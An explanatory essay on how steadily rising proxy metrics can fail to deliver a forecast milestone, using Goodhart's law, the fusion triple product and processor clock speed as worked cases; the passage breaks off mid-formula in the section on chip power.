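# When a steadily improving proxy metric failed to deliver the promised technological milestone

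## What a proxy metric promises and how the promise can fail

A proxy metric is a quantity that people track in place of a goal that is hard to measure or has not yet been reached. Fusion researchers track a number that combines the density, temperature and heat retention of a plasma, because they can measure it long before a fusion power station exists. Chip makers used to advertise clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, as shorthand for how fast a computer would run. AI developers report scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. In all three fields, people have seen the metric rise and concluded that a larger achievement would follow, sometimes by a particular year.

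School exams show why people use proxy metrics. Parents and governments want schools to teach children things they will still know and use in ten years. Universities have to decide whom to admit in June, when nobody can yet observe long-term learning, so they use exam scores instead.

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) attributes the need for proxies to three limits. Much of what a school achieves is invisible, so administrators need something they can observe and reward. They also cannot foresee everything a pupil will later need. Finally, they have to choose between applicants, and to rank them consistently they must put them all on a single scale, however rich the information behind it. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) adds limits of time and money. An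 exam has only so many questions, and a journal editor who would like to know whether other researchers can replicate a study has to accept or reject it before they have tried.

A school can follow its former pupils for ten years and find out how well their marks predicted what came later. Someone forecasting a machine that nobody has ever built can't check a proxy metric this way, because there is no past case in which the metric reached the right value and the machine then worked. The forecaster has to infer the connection from theory or analogy.

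### The four parts of a trend forecast

A trend in a metric becomes a forecast when someone adds a milestone, a link and a date. The milestone is the technological achievement that improvement in the metric should bring nearer. The link, which is the easiest of the three to forget, is the reason why improvement should have that effect.

An old line of argument about AI shows the form. Various people have tried to work out when an affordable computer would match the processing power of a human brain. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, discussed their attempts on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Written out in full as a forecast of human-level AI, the argument would go like this:

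- Metric: the processing power of a computer that people can afford.
- Milestone: AI with roughly the abilities of a human mind.
- Link: the brain does its work by processing information, so a machine with as much processing power could do the same work.
- Date: 2036 or earlier. Karnofsky thought in 2016 that affordable computers might already have matched the brain, and that they had a reasonable chance of doing so within twenty years in any case.

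Karnofsky did not make this forecast. He concluded from a colleague's review that the comparison with the brain had "very limited relevance" for forecasting what AI could do overall, and the four parts of the forecast show why. Extrapolation gives only the year in which the metric reaches a certain value, and the link is needed to turn that into a year for the milestone. The link also depends on an estimate of the required value, which here is the processing power of a brain. Suppose affordable computers had reached that estimate by 2016. Human-level AI had still not arrived, so either the estimate was too low or a computer needs something besides processing power, such as the right program to run.

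### Transformative AI as a milestone

The milestone needs to be defined as carefully as the metric, because a forecast can never turn out wrong if nobody could recognise the event it predicts. "Human-level AI" is loose in this way. Karnofsky's essay instead proposed "transformative AI", defined roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition is based on effects, a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities, for example by speeding up a very important branch of science enough.

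Karnofsky thought that the rough version left too much to judgement and supplied a more detailed one. Under it, any of the following would count:

- AI that can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI that can perform, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
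- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition itself.

Readers tended to picture too small a change when they read the term "transformative AI". In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser blames popular talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to a far more modest change. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the transition that followed the original industrial revolution is far larger than anything else on the chart, including the Black Death and both world wars. The term is still vague even when its scale is clear. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what it would mean for advances in AI to cause change comparable to the industrial revolution.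 The jobs-and-wages test is probably the most useful part of the definition for forecasting because it could be checked against labour statistics, while the rough version of the definition may only be usable in hindsight.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Two terms from logic help in examining a link. A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome cannot happen without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of oxygen, which is necessary for human life. Oxygen is not sufficient, because a planet with plenty of it may have no people on it. Being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk.

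A trend forecast works only if reaching a certain value of the metric is enough, or nearly enough, to achieve the milestone. The evidence often shows only that the value is necessary. Engineers may have excellent reasons to think that a machine cannot work below that value and still not know what else it needs.

Most metrics probably fit the philosopher J. L. Mackie's 1965 description of causes. Mackie argued that a cause is at least a necessary part of a set of conditions that are together enough to produce an effect. The part can't produce the effect alone, and a different set of conditions could also have produced it. On this view, reaching the required value of a metric is one of the conditions for one possible route to the milestone.

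It also matters whether the link describes a cause or only a correlation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the sentence "If Solange was present, it was a good seminar." Solange's remarks might make seminars good, or she might say little but be good at choosing which ones to attend. The attendance record would look the same either way. Suppose an organiser who wants better seminars pays her to attend every one. They will all improve if her remarks were the cause. But if she was only good at choosing, she will now sit through the dull ones too, and her presence will no longer be evidence that a seminar is good.

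### The ways a forecast fails

In the simplest failure, the metric stops improving before it reaches the required value. A forecaster extrapolates the trend past the last measured point, but whatever was driving the improvement gives out. The link between the metric and the milestone may have been sound, but it is never tested.

In other cases the metric reaches the forecast value on schedule, but the milestone does not follow because it also requires something the metric does not measure. For example, a computer could have the processing power of a brain but lack a suitable program. The forecaster has mistaken a necessary condition for a sufficient one. This mistake is hard to spot from the data because the metric keeps improving as forecast.

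A metric can reach its target without the milestone arriving because the target was set too low or because an ingredient is missing. If the target was too low, further progress on the metric will make up the difference and the forecast needs a later date, but no amount of further progress will supply a missing ingredient.

Finally, the metric can stop tracking the goal, so that a rise in the metric brings much less progress toward the goal than it used to, or none. Goodhart's law describes this kind of failure.

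### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money as a step towards controlling inflation. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country chose the measure that had shown the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The economist Charles Goodhart describes this in *Goodhart’s law* (2018), a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted. He found it remarkable that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets, though he grants that the oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 would have disturbed such relationships anyway.

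That detail matters most. Anyone who picks the steadiest-looking of several series is partly selecting for luck, and should expect the chosen series to look ordinary afterwards. Luck does not explain why it would look worse than the rest. Goodhart attributed this to the targeting itself. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he said that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He intended this as a "humorous, throwaway line" and had only limited evidence for it.

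The version most people know came two decades later. "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities. (Keith Hoskin had published a near-identical sentence the year before, and Strathern cited him.)

John and colleagues argue that rewarding an imperfect proxy creates pressure for it to drift away from the goal, but that the drift is not inevitable because other forces may hold the pressure in check. The pressure arises when people gain or lose by the proxy and the system is complicated enough that they can raise it without doing much for the goal. Both conditions were present in Hanoi in 1902, when French officials offered one cent for every rat tail. Residents brought in thousands, but rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, and some people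 bred rats for the bounty. The drift is smaller where the proxy has a direct causal link to the goal, or where the people who set the target suffer if the goal isn't met.

The relationship between a metric and its goal can weaken without anyone cheating. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. In the adversarial one, other people exploit the metric for their own ends, as in Hanoi. In the causal one, an intervention breaks the path between metric and goal, as when a teacher raises test scores by changing the marks, which teaches the students nothing. The regressional and extremal mechanisms require only a search for high values of the metric.

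The regressional mechanism comes down to simple statistics. Let the metric M be the goal G plus a random error. Whoever selects the cases with the highest M gets cases with high G and also cases with lucky errors. If goal and error are independent and follow normal distributions centred on zero, with variances τ² and σ², then the average value of the goal among cases where the metric equals m is

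m × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

With equal variances, a case that scores 10 on the metric has an average goal value of 5. The goal falls short by a predictable proportion and still rises with the metric, so a forecaster can work with the metric.

The extremal mechanism is more serious for forecasts. People learn how a metric relates to a goal within some range of values, but the relationship may differ outside that range. For example, wind speed varies with height differently near the ground than above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so a rule fitted to measurements from a mast will fail for a balloon that flies high enough. Every forecast that depends on a metric reaching a record value runs this risk, because nobody has observed the relationship at that value.

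The damage depends on how often the metric and the goal disagree by a very large amount. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, where they write the goal as the metric plus a discrepancy and study the correlation between metric and goal as optimisation drives the metric up. If the discrepancy's distribution has a long tail, meaning that extreme values are relatively likely, the highest scores can come mainly from huge discrepancies. Pushing the metric further may then be useless for the goal, which they call the weak Goodhart's law, or harmful to it, which they call the strong Goodhart's law.

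However, a lost correlation does not by itself prove that a metric has failed. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) uses correlation only as a first check and also examines the expected value of the goal as the metric rises. For example, marks among the top hundred candidates in a national exam may be unrelated to who knows more, but all hundred may still know a great deal.

### Late arrivals, other routes and stalled metrics

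A forecast can also be wrong only about the date, as when the milestone arrives fifteen years late by the expected route. Or the milestone can arrive by a route the metric did not describe, which Mackie's account of causes allows for because a different set of conditions can produce the same effect. An investor who needed the machine by a given year would count both as failures, but neither shows that the machine was impossible. A forecast can also be right about the date and only partly right about the reason. This would be true of the brain-power forecast if human-level AI appeared before 2036 mainly because of better training methods. A fair verdict on an old forecast therefore has to record whether the metric reached its predicted value, whether and when the milestone came, and whether it came through the link between them.

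Popular accounts of these episodes tend to describe a metric that rose smoothly while the goal stalled. Both claims need checking in each case. In some of the best-known examples the metric stalled too. Processor clock speed, for instance, stopped climbing steadily in the mid-2000s. If the metric stalled, the question is what had been driving its rise. If it kept rising, the fault lies either in the assumed link between the metric and the goal or in the metric value thought necessary to reach it. Finding the fault requires evidence about the goal that does not come from the metric. Officials in Hanoi, for example, could not learn how many rats the city had by counting tails.

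## What the metric leaves out: the fusion triple product

The first check on a trend forecast is to list everything the milestone needs and then mark the items the metric measures. Fusion power is a good example because nobody has yet built a fusion power station, even though physicists can derive the metric from the fuel's energy balance, have data going back to 1957, and know roughly what value a station would need.

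Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. The easiest fuel to burn is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Nuclei repel one another, so they fuse at a useful rate only at around 100 million degrees or more. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons, and no solid container can hold it. Most reactor designs therefore confine the plasma with magnetic fields. The most successful is the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber that Soviet physicists invented. Laser fusion instead uses lasers to crush a tiny pellet of fuel so fast that some of it burns before the pellet flies apart.

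### Deriving the triple product

In 1955 the physicist J. D. Lawson worked out the conditions a plasma must meet for a fusion reactor to be useful. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, go through his argument and extend it to a plasma that leaks heat. His argument rests on the fact that a plasma stays at a steady temperature only if heating equals losses.

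Take a cubic metre of plasma at temperature T. It contains n nuclei, half of them deuterium and half tritium, and n electrons.

- Fusion reactions happen at a rate of n²R/4 per second. R is the reactivity, which depends only on the temperature.
- Each reaction releases an energy E. A neutron carries off 80% of it and escapes. The other 20% goes to a helium nucleus, which the magnetic field traps, so fusion heats the plasma with a power of 0.2 × n²RE/4.
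- Let Q be the fusion power divided by the heating power that the plasma absorbs from outside. The outside heating is then (1/Q) × n²RE/4.
- The plasma holds 3nT of heat. If that much heat would leak out in τ seconds, the loss is 3nT/τ. Physicists call τ the energy confinement time.

Heating equals losses when

(0.2 + 1/Q) × n²RE/4 = 3nT/τ.

Cancelling one n, rearranging and multiplying both sides by T gives

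nTτ = 12T² / [(0.2 + 1/Q) × RE].

The left-hand side is the triple product of density, temperature and confinement time. The right-hand side depends only on the temperature and on Q. Physicists measure these temperatures in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees. Between about 10 and 20 keV, the reactivity rises roughly as the square of the temperature, so T²/R hardly changes and each value of Q corresponds to roughly one triple product. Outside that range, the triple product for a given Q also depends on the temperature.

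The full calculation also subtracts the energy that the plasma radiates as X-rays. For a uniform plasma, Wurzel and Hsu find that Q = 1 needs a triple product of at least 4.6 × 10²⁰ m⁻³ keV s. Ignition, the state in which fusion alone keeps the plasma hot, needs 2.9 × 10²¹. Real plasmas are hotter in the middle than at the edge, and physicists usually quote the values at the centre. With the simple parabolic profile that Wurzel and Hsu use to approximate a tokamak, ignition needs about 5 × 10²¹. That is a fair round target for a deuterium-tritium plant, though a plant that keeps some outside heating needs a little less and one with impurities in its plasma needs more.

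Lawson himself required a gain of only 2, less than ignition, assuming that a plant could turn a third of its energy output into a useful form. People now tend to use "the Lawson criterion" to mean ignition. In an update, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, Wurzel and Hsu (2025) recommend the plural "criteria", because the temperature has to be right as well as the product of density and time.

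### The record, and where it stopped

In 1968 Soviet physicists announced that their tokamaks had reached 10 million degrees and held their heat for up to 20 thousandths of a second. The best comparable machine at Princeton had managed 1 million degrees and one thousandth of a second. According to IFP's *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), a history from a US think tank, physicists elsewhere suspected that a few stray fast particles had distorted the Soviet measurements. Such particles had already led a British team to an embarrassing error in 1957. The Soviets invited British scientists to check the temperature with a new laser thermometer, and in 1969 the British confirmed the result. By 1972 seventeen tokamaks were under construction outside the Soviet Union.

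Wurzel and Hsu tabulate what these machines and their successors achieved. The last column below is the time between rows divided by the number of doublings.

| Date | Tokamak | Triple product (m⁻³ keV s) | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | |
| 1978 | Alcator A, United States | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.9 years |
| 1984 | Alcator C, United States | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 years |
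| November 1991 | Joint European Torus (JET), England | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | about 3 years |
| February 1995 | Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), United States | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | about 9 years |

The triple product rose by a factor of almost 40,000 in 26 years, which is about fifteen doublings, or one every 20 months, but growth slowed steeply during that time. A forecaster who extended the 1969–1978 trend would have expected the triple product to reach 5 × 10²¹ in about 1985, while one who used the 26-year average in 1995 would have expected it around the end of 1999.

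Neither forecast came close, because the best tokamak triple product stopped rising. TFTR's 1995 result, about a sixth of the target, was still the tokamak record when Wurzel and Hsu updated their tables in August 2025. Their text gives the year as 1996, but their data table lists the exact day in 1995.

Even the fast years look less impressive beside other young technologies. Fission reactors, for example, went from half a watt in 1942 to ten million watts in 1954. IFP objects to the common comparison with the growth of computer chips because chips already worked when engineers were making them better, whereas a machine that barely works can become twice as good and still barely work.

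### Where the triple product and the gain part

The triple product matters because it should predict gain. Scientific gain, also written Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the heating energy that enters the machine's vacuum vessel or strikes the laser target. For magnetic machines, it is close to the Q in the derivation because the plasma absorbs around 90% of the heating. But the gain that corresponds to a given triple product depends on temperature, and temperatures differ enormously among the record shots.

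When TFTR set its record, its central temperature was 43 keV, far above the 10 to 30 keV range in which the triple product is a reliable metric. At 43 keV, a further rise in temperature still increases the triple product in proportion but adds little fusion. TFTR released 2.8 megawatts of fusion power for 17 megawatts of heating, a gain of 0.16. In October 1997 JET reached a gain of 0.63 at 28 keV, with a triple product of about 4.7 × 10²⁰, roughly 40% lower than TFTR's. JET's gain is the highest of any tokamak in Wurzel and Hsu's tables, but the shot doesn't appear on their chart of record triple products.

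MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories that compresses a magnetised cylinder of fuel, had the opposite problem. In 2018 its triple product passed 10²¹, which at 20 keV would mean a gain of about 1, but its temperature was only 2.6 keV. Lawson had calculated that below 4.3 keV a deuterium-tritium plasma radiates away more energy than its own fusion supplies, however dense it is. Higher density can make up for a shorter confinement time, and vice versa, but neither can make up for too low a temperature. Wurzel and Hsu say temperature "should be carefully scrutinized when evaluating any triple-product claim".

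At the National Ignition Facility (NIF), the laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, the triple product fell slightly between a shot in August 2017 and one in August 2021, from 1.7 × 10²² to 1.6 × 10²², while the gain rose from 0.03 to 0.69. The later shot was much hotter, at 10.9 keV against 4.5, and its fuel had begun to burn outwards from the centre. The burn blew the pellet apart sooner, so it stayed compressed for 89 trillionths of a second instead of 154. That shorter time lowers the triple product, even though it is a side effect of the burn the physicists wanted. The triple product has declined in NIF's best shots since then, and Wurzel and Hsu end its curve at the 2021 shot and plot gain instead. This is the extremal mechanism of Goodhart's law, with the relationship between triple product and gain failing at ignition.

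Gain figures also need careful reading. In 1992 JET's physicists reported a Q of 1.14, but they had run a plasma without tritium and calculated what it would have done with tritium. Tritium shots five years later gave 0.63. "Ignition" has more than one definition. NIF ignited in August 2021 by the physical definition, in which the burn spreads through the fuel, and in December 2022 by the US National Academies' definition, in which fusion energy exceeds laser energy. In the 2022 shot, about 2 megajoules of laser light released 3.1 megajoules of fusion energy.

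### From gain to electricity

Scientific gain leaves out the electricity that a plant uses to make its laser light or its heating beams. Wurzel and Hsu define two broader measures. Wall-plug gain is the fusion energy divided by the electricity that the machine draws. Engineering gain is the electricity that a plant sends to the grid divided by the electricity that it feeds back into itself, and it follows from

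engineering gain = h × e × (Q + 1) − 1,

where h is the fraction of the plant's heat that becomes electricity and e is the fraction of the plant's own electricity that arrives as heating.

The highest gain in Wurzel and Hsu's tables is 4.13, from an April 2025 NIF shot in which 2.1 megajoules of laser light released 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy. Suppose a power station fired this shot with a laser that turned 10% of its electricity into light, and its steam turbines converted 40% of the heat into electricity. Wurzel and Hsu give both percentages as typical of laser fusion plants, not as measurements of NIF, which exists mainly for nuclear weapons research.

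| Energy per shot, in megajoules | April 2025 shot | Same laser pulse at a gain of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity into the laser | 21 | 21 |
| Laser light on the target | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Fusion energy released | 8.6 | 210 |
| Electricity generated from the heat | 4.3 | 85 |
| Net electricity | −17 | +64 |

The shot that quadrupled its laser energy would have lost four-fifths of the electricity it used, and its wall-plug gain would have been 0.4. Wurzel and Hsu regard a wall-plug gain of 1 as fusion's real "Kitty Hawk moment", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. On these assumptions, a laser plant would need a scientific gain of 24 just to power itself. Wurzel and Hsu's rule of thumb is a gain of about 100 for laser fusion and about 20 for magnetic fusion, which heats its fuel more efficiently.

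By the same formula, a machine could deliver net power at a gain of only 0.5 if it recovered 95% of its output as electricity and 90% of the electricity it fed back became heating. No steam plant comes near those figures, but they show that a gain of 1 is not strictly necessary for a power station, and it is not sufficient either.

### The rest of the list

The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) lists twenty-one things that a demonstration reactor needs. The triple product bears on only four of them, all in plasma physics: how performance scales with size and temperature, how to keep impurities out, how much pressure a magnetic field can hold, and how burning fuel behaves. The other seventeen are engineering and economic requirements, from superconducting magnets to maintenance, and a reactor with an excellent triple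 product could still fail on any of them.

The triple product leaves out how long a machine can keep running. TFTR and JET could sustain their fusion power for only a few seconds, and a power station has to run for months. In 2021 and 2023, JET's physicists aimed for long pulses instead of records. They released 69 megajoules in a single shot, about five times as much as in the best shot of 1997, while the gain dropped to 0.37. The triple products that Wurzel and Hsu extracted from these campaigns are also well below JET's record, so anyone following only the metric would have seen a decline despite the progress on longer pulses.

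For laser fusion, the equivalent is repetition rate. To release 1,000 megawatts of fusion power at 8.6 megajoules a shot, a plant would need to fire about 116 times a second. At a gain of 100 from the same laser pulse, five shots a second would be enough. NIF had eight shots with a gain above 1 in the 28 months to April 2025.

A plant also has to make its own tritium by surrounding the plasma with a blanket of lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons strike it. Each fusion reaction uses up one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, so unless the blanket multiplies neutrons, every neutron that misses the lithium leaves the plant one tritium nucleus short. The planners of 1976 counted the blanket and tritium handling as separate problems.

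The same neutrons gradually damage the inside of the reactor and make it radioactive. Higher fusion power produces more neutrons, so improving the plasma makes this problem harder to solve.

A plant must also be available for most of the year and possible to repair. The tokamak's severest critics have focused on these requirements, because its ring-shaped chamber passes through its own magnets, which complicates construction and repair. Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, thought the tokamak the most assured route to net fusion energy, but he called it "cumbersome" as a power plant and wrote that most people would prefer a cylinder with all the machinery on the outside. Robert Hirsch, who headed the US programme from 1972, had pushed for ever larger tokamaks and planned TFTR. Yet by 1985, according to IFP, he thought the design probably impractical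 and complained that years of research had not dealt with the "fatal flaws" of its geometry. His criticism carries more weight than an outsider's because he had reason to defend the tokamak.

Finally, the triple product leaves out cost, which may be the decisive factor. Wurzel and Hsu observed in 2021 that most private fusion companies had chosen designs with lower triple products than the tokamak because they expected those designs to make cheaper or more acceptable plants. The best-funded company, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, did choose the tokamak.

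### Was the money missing?

Many fusion researchers offer another explanation, which is that governments never paid for the programme. Their best evidence is the 1976 plan, which set out five levels of funding and the date at which each might lead to a demonstration reactor. The three middle paths were projected to cost between $14.8 billion and $16.2 billion in 1978 dollars and to produce a reactor between 1993 and 2005, with the slowest path costing the most. The reference case aimed at 1998. The planners warned that on the lowest path, which just kept research going at some arbitrary level, a practical system "might never be built".

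In 1980 Congress passed an act calling for a $20 billion, twenty-year effort to build a demonstration plant by about 2000. President Carter signed it in October, Ronald Reagan took office the following January, and nobody carried out the plan. The table compares the budgets in the 1976 reference case with the actual budgets, which come from Dean and, for the peak year of 1984, from IFP.

| Fiscal year | Reference plan, millions of 1978 dollars | Actual, millions of dollars at the time |
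|---|---|---|
| 1984 | about 650 | 469 |
| 1990 | 746 | 318 |
| 1995 | 1,041 | 365 |
| 1996 | 852 | 244 |
| 1997 | 703 | 225 |

The planned sums are in 1978 dollars and the actual ones are not, so inflation makes the true gap wider than it looks. IFP finds that after the peak, US funding stayed below even the path that might never produce a reactor. The plan was to follow TFTR with an ignition test reactor, then an experimental power reactor, then the demonstration plant, but the United States built none of them. It cancelled three proposed successors to TFTR, in 1990, 1991 and 1996, and then shut down TFTR.

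In *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research*, Dean blames a "weak-willed government" and maintains that fusion had been ready for engineering development for more than twenty years. Dean chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan, so he is defending his own forecast. He has a good case about the date, because the forecast of a reactor by 1998 was conditional on a budget that never came, so the missing reactor doesn't refute it. Lack of money also explains much of why the triple product stalled. Tokamaks improved mainly by getting bigger (doubling the radius might quadruple the confinement time), and governments stopped building bigger ones.

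The funding explanation does not show that more money would have produced a power station. More money might have led to earlier failures as well as earlier successes. The planners made their dates depend on physics and engineering results as well as budgets, and said they could not quantify the risk. The funded machines also missed their targets. TFTR's builders designed it to reach a gain of 1, but its best was 0.28. NIF cost $4 billion instead of the planned $2.1 billion, opened in 2009 instead of 2002, and took another thirteen years to release more energy than its laser delivered.

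Funding also depended on the results. Oil prices fell by almost 70% in real terms between 1981 and 1986, which removed the urgency, but politicians had also seen little return on what they had already spent. A forecaster should treat continued funding as a condition for reaching the milestone, and expect it to weaken if the milestone keeps being delayed.

The cuts fell hard on items the triple product leaves out. In the mid-1990s the US government moved fusion from its energy budget to its science budget and began to judge the programme by the quality of its science. In 2004 Dean described the engineering side as "a skeleton of what it once was". The two explanations therefore overlap, because a shortage of money is one reason work on tritium, materials and maintenance lagged so far behind work on plasma.

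### SPARC, ITER and laser fusion in 2026

Two tokamaks now under construction should break TFTR's record if they work as designed. ITER, an international project in the south of France, aims for a gain of 10. Its builders began construction in 2006 and expected to switch it on in 2016. The official cost has since risen from about $5 billion to $22 billion. Based on the schedule ITER announced in 2024, Wurzel and Hsu project that it will reach a triple product of 7.4 × 10²¹ in 2039.

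SPARC is much smaller than ITER and much closer to operating. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building it around a new kind of superconducting magnet, whose strength makes up for the machine's smaller size. Wurzel and Hsu's projection for 2027 works out at a triple product of about 6.2 × 10²¹, nearly eight times TFTR's record. In August 2026, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, by the company's head of content (Shankland, 2026), said that SPARC would start operating "in coming months", first making a plasma at low power and then working up towards a gain above 1. The company had tested thirteen of the main magnets and found them practically identical. Its head of plasma physics calls a gain of 1 "not an extremely difficult milestone" for a machine designed to exceed 10. These claims all come from the company, but investors seem to agree. *Commonwealth Fusion Systems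 raises a further USD1 billion* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the company raised another $1 billion that month, the largest round for any fusion company since its own $1.8 billion in 2021.

As of August 2026, NIF, a laser facility, was the only fusion machine to have passed a gain of 1. Its gain of 4.13 is about a twenty-fifth of what a laser fusion plant would need. Dean pointed out in 2004 that, whatever NIF achieved with single shots, such a plant would first require a new facility that could fire repeatedly.

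Shankland adds that a gain above 1 will prove that the company has the core physics, engineering, manufacturing and operations for ARC, its planned power station. The 1976 list supports a narrower claim. Success would be strong evidence about the plasma and the magnets, but weak evidence about whether a lithium blanket can keep ARC supplied with fuel, how often its owners will have to shut it down to replace damaged parts, and what its electricity will cost.

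## What drives the curve and where it stops: processor clock speed

The second check on a trend forecast is to split the trend into its drivers and look for a limit on each. The fusion triple product rose mainly because governments paid for bigger tokamaks, and it stalled when that funding stopped. Clock speed is a clearer example because it had two drivers of about equal strength, and engineers had measured both before the rise ended.

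A processor works in time with an electronic clock. At each tick, every part of the chip finishes a small piece of work and passes on the result, so a 2 GHz processor takes two billion steps a second. The goal was a computer that ran people's programs faster, and it seemed obvious that more steps per second would achieve this.

### What the industry expected

Chip makers and their suppliers used to plan together through the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a document that covered the next fifteen years. The 2001 edition projected clock speeds of 6.7 GHz in 2007, 11.5 GHz in 2010 and 28.8 GHz in 2016, according to the lecture slides *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002). Kahng chaired the roadmap's design group, which set these figures. The industry had grown more optimistic since the 1999 edition, which had projected 4.15 GHz for 2005, according to the trade news site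 Design & Reuse (2001). The 2001 edition raised that projection to 5.2 GHz.

Newspapers were optimistic too. In February 2002 the New York Times ran *The Increase In Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing* (Markoff, 2002), which reported that Intel's engineers had run part of a processor at 10 GHz in the laboratory. The fastest Pentium 4 on sale ran at 2.2 GHz, but the corresponding part of that chip already ran at twice that speed, 4.4 GHz. The laboratory part was therefore a little over twice as fast as the one on sale, rather than almost five times as fast.

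The projections also appeared in writing about AI. Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) has a chart of clock speeds whose points for 2001 to 2016 come from the roadmap's 2002 update, according to the chart's source note, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*.

At first the chips on sale kept up. The actual speeds below come from Markoff, *Intel stops the clock race* (Silicon Semiconductor, 2004), *High Performance Processors in a Power Limited World* (a 2006 talk by Naffziger, an engineer at Intel's rival AMD) and *A Decade at the Ceiling* (Semiconductor Engineering).

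| Projection in the 2001 roadmap | Fast processors on sale |
|---|---|
| 2.3 GHz in 2002 | 2.2 GHz (February 2002) |
| 4.0 GHz in 2004 | 3.6 GHz (October 2004) |
| 5.6 GHz in 2006 | under 4 GHz (2006) |
| 19.3 GHz in 2013 | 4.0 GHz (June 2014) |

The 2014 chip could reach 4.4 GHz in bursts, but its standard speed was only slightly higher than that of a 2004 Pentium 4. The roadmap's forecast was about 10% too high in 2004 and almost five times too high by 2014.

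### Faster gates and shorter stages

A processor handles instructions in stages, like cars on an assembly line, in an arrangement called a pipeline. Each stage contains a chain of logic gates, which are small switching circuits. A clock tick has to last long enough for a signal to get through the longest chain. Designers can therefore shorten the tick by making the gates faster or by using more stages with fewer gates in each.

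According to ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001), a chapter of the roadmap, clock speed had doubled with every generation of chips. Smaller and therefore faster transistors contributed a factor of about 1.4, and shorter pipeline stages contributed another 1.4.

Hrishikesh, Jouppi and colleagues traced the same split between faster gates and shorter pipeline stages through seven generations of Intel processors in *The Optimal Logic Depth Per Pipeline Stage is 6 to 8 FO4*. One FO4 is the time a simple gate takes to drive four copies of itself. This time shrinks as smaller transistors make gates faster, so a stage's length in FO4 measures its chain of gates regardless of how fast each gate is. Between 1990 and 2002, Intel's clock speed rose about sixtyfold, from 33 MHz to 2 GHz. Faster gates contributed a factor of 8, and designers contributed a factor of 7 by cutting each stage from 84 FO4 to 12.

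*CPU DB*, a 2012 analysis of 790 processors by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, estimates that chips would have been running at only about 500 MHz without the shorter stages.

Nobody can keep shortening the stages indefinitely, and the 2001 roadmap gives three reasons:

- Circuits cannot generate a clean clock pulse for a tick shorter than 6 to 8 units.
- Every stage needs a latch, a circuit that holds the result until the next tick. A latch costs 1 to 3 units however little work the stage does, so it wastes a growing share of a shorter tick.
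- Some jobs, such as adding two 64-bit numbers or fetching data from the nearest memory, are awkward to split. They put the practical minimum at around 14 to 16 units.

A forecaster could have calculated how much more the second driver could contribute. The roadmap put current designs at 26 units, which is 1.6 times its practical minimum of 16. Hrishikesh and colleagues, who calibrated the unit differently, put them at 12, about 1.5 times the 7.8 they found best for ordinary programs, so the two ratios are close. At a factor of 1.4 per generation, the second driver would run out in little more than one generation, or around 2004.

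The roadmap took this into account. Kahng's slides include the line "No more doubling of clock frequency at each node", a node being a generation of chips. The projected speeds rise by 32% a year until 2005 and then by an average of 17% a year, which is about the rate at which gates had been getting faster. The forecasters who projected 28.8 GHz for 2016 had correctly separated the causes of the trend and left out the one that was about to fail.

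Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues at the University of Texas had split it even earlier and reached a lower figure. Their 2000 paper, *Clock Rate versus IPC*, predicted that growth in clock speed would soon fall from 50% a year to between 12% and 17%. The 1999 roadmap had projected 13.5 GHz for the chips that the industry expected in 2014. They pointed out that this required stages of less than 6 units, when even 8 would be hard to achieve. With stages of 16 units they got 5 GHz, and the chip that Intel announced in 2014 ran at 4 GHz. Some of that accuracy was luck, because they based their figure on delays in gates and wires, but heat stopped clock speeds from rising.

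### Dennard scaling and the limit on power

The roadmap's projection depended on the first driver, smaller transistors, continuing to raise clock speed. Transistors kept shrinking, but chip makers could no longer run them faster without overheating the chip.

The power that a transistor uses in switching is roughly

P = C × V² × f,

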